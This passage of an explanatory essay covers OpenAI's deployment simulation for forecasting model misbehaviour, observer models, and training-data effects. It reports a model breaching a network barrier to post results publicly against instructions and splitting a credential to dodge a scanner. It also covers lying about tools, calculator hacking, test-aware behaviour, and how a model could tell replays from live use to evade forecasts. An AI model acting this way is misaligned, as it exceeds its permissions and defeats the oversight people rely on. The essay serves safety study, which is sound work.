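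OpenAI also compared 60 forecast rates with the real rates and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 to 20 counts the same as going from 100 to 200. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and a forecaster can do well by knowing which are common. Forecasts that were all exactly ten times too low would still have a perfect correlation of 1. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

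Before looking at the outcomes, the team had committed to a stricter test, which scores each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation beat the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

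| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast implied that this behaviour had almost disappeared, but it had become three times as common.

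Before release, a developer can see which changes the forecast predicts but not which rates will actually change, so success on the large changes is hard to use. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight had the right direction. Williams and colleagues instead predict direction by comparing simulated rates for both models. This is probably wiser, because an error that affects both simulations in the same way does not affect the comparison.

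Only the first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts was made before the model's release. The team recorded it on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and recorded a revised set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have influenced the revised forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. On the corrected figures, the simulation predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did for six of nine kinds of forbidden content.

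### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real service, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer real GPT-5.4 conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come mainly from the conditions. They then measured the effect of changing the conversations by comparing these results with GPT-5.4's replies to old GPT-5.2 conversations.

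Most of the largest errors arose because the team did not perfectly reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. If it had, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, not 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. This is encouraging, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But errors in reproducing the conditions and errors in predicting users' requests sometimes offset each other, so fixing one could make some forecasts worse.

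The rate of a typical misbehaviour also varied more within one model's release period than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues conclude that forecasting from only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified 64% of the time which of two models would do better.

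### New failures and rare ones

The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that their auditor would have caught it before release, though this is only one example and a fairly common behaviour. The auditor found no new kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4. If it detects every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, as the team assumes, then probably none occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies.

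Rare failures are harder to predict. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has less than a one in ten chance of including a case. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handled a billion messages a day could have nearly 5,000 such failures daily.

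Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the totals. This should help with rare failures that old conversations can provoke, if someone can guess which conversations those are. OpenAI still uses targeted tests and people who try to make the model misbehave.

### Whether the model notices

To find out whether the simulation looked like a test, Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classed 98.9 to 100% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, often because of exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. They classed 5.38% of real conversations as tests, mostly when users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports that they classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

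The model's written reasoning showed the same pattern. GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or oversight in 62 to 76% of alignment tests but in 0.12% of real conversations. On this and the other two measures of awareness, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

These results are good, but like those of other detection experiments, they put no upper limit on the statistical distance between replayed and live conversations, because a replay might differ from a live conversation in some way that doesn't make it look like a test.

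Coding agents are harder to simulate because they run commands and edit files as they work. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of each command. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past results, and read-only access to network services.

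A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the model making up the results had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when the model had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, on 54,218 coding tasks. The judge picked the simulated continuation 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was somewhat easier to spot than before. Astra also expressed awareness of testing much more often than the models in the original sessions had. Tools may be one cause. In the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant says that models mention testing when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real use and simulation.

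Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks, against 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This suggests that Astra's lower count was not only the result of behaving well when it said it suspected a test, although it may have had suspicions that it didn't write down.

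### A model that knows about the method

OpenAI has published its method of replaying old conversations, so later models may well have learned about it. This need not make the forecasts inaccurate, because a model still has to tell which situation it is in to behave well in replays and badly after release. A model that can't tell, like Drescher's simulated player, can look safe in replays only by behaving safely everywhere.

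Outthinking the predictor doesn't help a model evade the forecast either, because OpenAI runs the model instead of reasoning about what it will do. The copy in the simulation is exactly as capable as the released model. Each reply ends after a limited amount of computation, so the predictor doesn't run out of time as it does against Turing-style programs.

The method would fail if a model could reliably distinguish replays from live conversations. One possible clue is that the earlier replies in a replay come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that models react to the style of whichever model wrote a transcript, so a new model might recognise that the earlier replies were not its own. OpenAI could remove this clue by replaying only the first message of each conversation, but it would then learn nothing about longer ones.

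The age of the replayed conversations is a clue that is harder to remove, because they all took place before the new model's release. A model that misbehaved only when a user mentioned an event that occurred after the release would pass every replay, however many OpenAI ran. Engineers could change the dates in old conversations, but they couldn't add news of events that hadn't happened yet.

The method can also fail without any attempt to evade it, because people may use a more capable model for things they never asked of the old one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. For one task, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that cut it off from the internet, then posted the results on a public website.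 Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed failures of this sort, though the company doesn't say whether they included deployment simulation. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. In another case, the model split a security credential in two so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. Each step of such a plan can look acceptable by itself, so a grader given only one reply may miss the plan.

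A good record could also be misleading, because OpenAI uses the same grader for the forecast and the check. If a model hides its dishonesty so well that the grader never detects it, the forecast and the measured rate will both be close to zero, and the forecast will appear correct. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect several kinds of dishonesty, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

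Finally, an alarming forecast may lead OpenAI to retrain the model or hold it back, and then nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. The published record therefore covers only models that OpenAI was willing to release.

### Predictors trained from the model itself

Deployment simulation shows how often a model misbehaves but not why, and a bad reply that looks innocent can fool the grader. A predictor that can use the model's internal computation may do better. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes one called an observer, which is the same model answering in a different role. The researchers added turns to the usual conversation between user and assistant, in which somebody asks the observer about the assistant. The observer has the same weights as the assistant, so it can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's replies.

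The researchers trained the observer on Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download, using questions whose answers they could check:

- Before the assistant replied, the observer had to say what the reply would be like. The researchers compared its answer with several replies that the assistant had given to the same message.
- After a reply, it had to identify a hidden instruction that had shaped the reply, such as to talk like a pirate.
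- In a later stage, it had to estimate how likely the assistant was to show some behaviour if the user's message were changed in a particular way. A proper scoring rule rewarded accurate probabilities.

They then tested whether the observer could identify replies in which the assistant flattered a user, lied under pressure, cheated on a coding task or otherwise misled people. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over five tests, where guessing scores 0.5.

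| Who or what judges the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, after the same training | 0.877 |
| The assistant, after training in general honesty | 0.864 |
| A more capable model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| A program that translates the assistant's internal activity into words | 0.796 |
| The assistant, with no extra training | 0.776 |

Two larger models that received the observer's training data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights, and not only from what its training questions teach it about Qwen. Some of the tests were small, however, and the one for cheating had only 40 cases. When the observer reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as that of a larger outside model that also reasoned.

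The observer learned to make forecasts during training, but all five tests concern replies that the assistant had already given, so they do not show how good its forecasts are. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports mixed results from earlier work on self-prediction. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models predict their own behaviour better than other models predict it, but Zeng and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained to predict themselves don't always have this advantage.

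Although the model is forecasting its own behaviour, the observer avoids the contradiction in Wolpert's question "Is your answer no?" because it answers questions about the assistant, and the researchers keep its answers out of the assistant's view. If the assistant could read these predictions, it could act against them.

Keeping the answers hidden may not be enough, because the observer and the assistant are the same network. The assistant may be able to work out whatever the observer can, which would make the observer's prediction a replicated one. Training the observer also raised the score for asking the assistant directly about its own conduct, from 0.776 to 0.892. That effect was welcome, but the researchers warn that a misaligned assistant might likewise corrupt the observer. They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since this could teach it to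 evade the observer.

### Forecasts in the training data

Language models learn from text that includes many predictions about how AI systems will behave, and a model might come to act as this text leads it to expect an AI to act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training small models from scratch on the same general text, with different amounts of writing about AI.

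They then gave each model thousands of imaginary situations with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any training as an assistant. The researchers had written extra training texts about situations like those in the first column, but not like those in the second.

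| Training text | Situations like those in the extra texts | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The models tended to conform to their training text, so a prediction that AIs will behave well may be partly self-fulfilling. Predictions of bad behaviour had a weaker effect, as the extra texts about it raised the rate by only 6 points in the first column and not at all in the second. However, the model trained on almost no text about AI did much better than the one trained on ordinary text, which suggests that existing writing about AI does some harm.

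The effect of the hopeful texts persisted after all the models received the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these texts chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the gloomy texts also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, although adding gloomy texts only near the end of the first stage of training caused lasting harm.

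The extra texts described an AI in a particular situation, the action it took, and why it rejected the alternative, so they may have worked as lessons in good behaviour as well as predictions. A bare statement that most AIs behave well might have much less effect. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that their models were far less capable than the leading ones, and that choosing between two written options is a crude measure of how a model would act.

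The texts were about AIs in general, whereas OpenAI's forecasts are about one particular model. Such a forecast can't be in the model's original training data, because OpenAI makes it by running the finished model. If OpenAI then trained the model on the forecast, it would get a slightly different model that needed a new forecast, much as MacKay's observer had to revise her description once the man believed it. But a model that can search the web might look up the forecast, and later models may learn from what OpenAI published about earlier ones.

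Neither Williams and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues report an experiment in which a model is shown a forecast of its own behaviour, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* doesn't report one either. Researchers could run such a test fairly easily by telling a model that it will lie about tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies, telling other copies 20 or 2,000, and replaying the same conversations with each. No single reply could prove any of these figures wrong, but the overall rate of lying could still differ from the one announced. If that rate rose or fell smoothly with the announced figure, at least one figure would be a fixed point, which OpenAI could publish without making it inaccurate.
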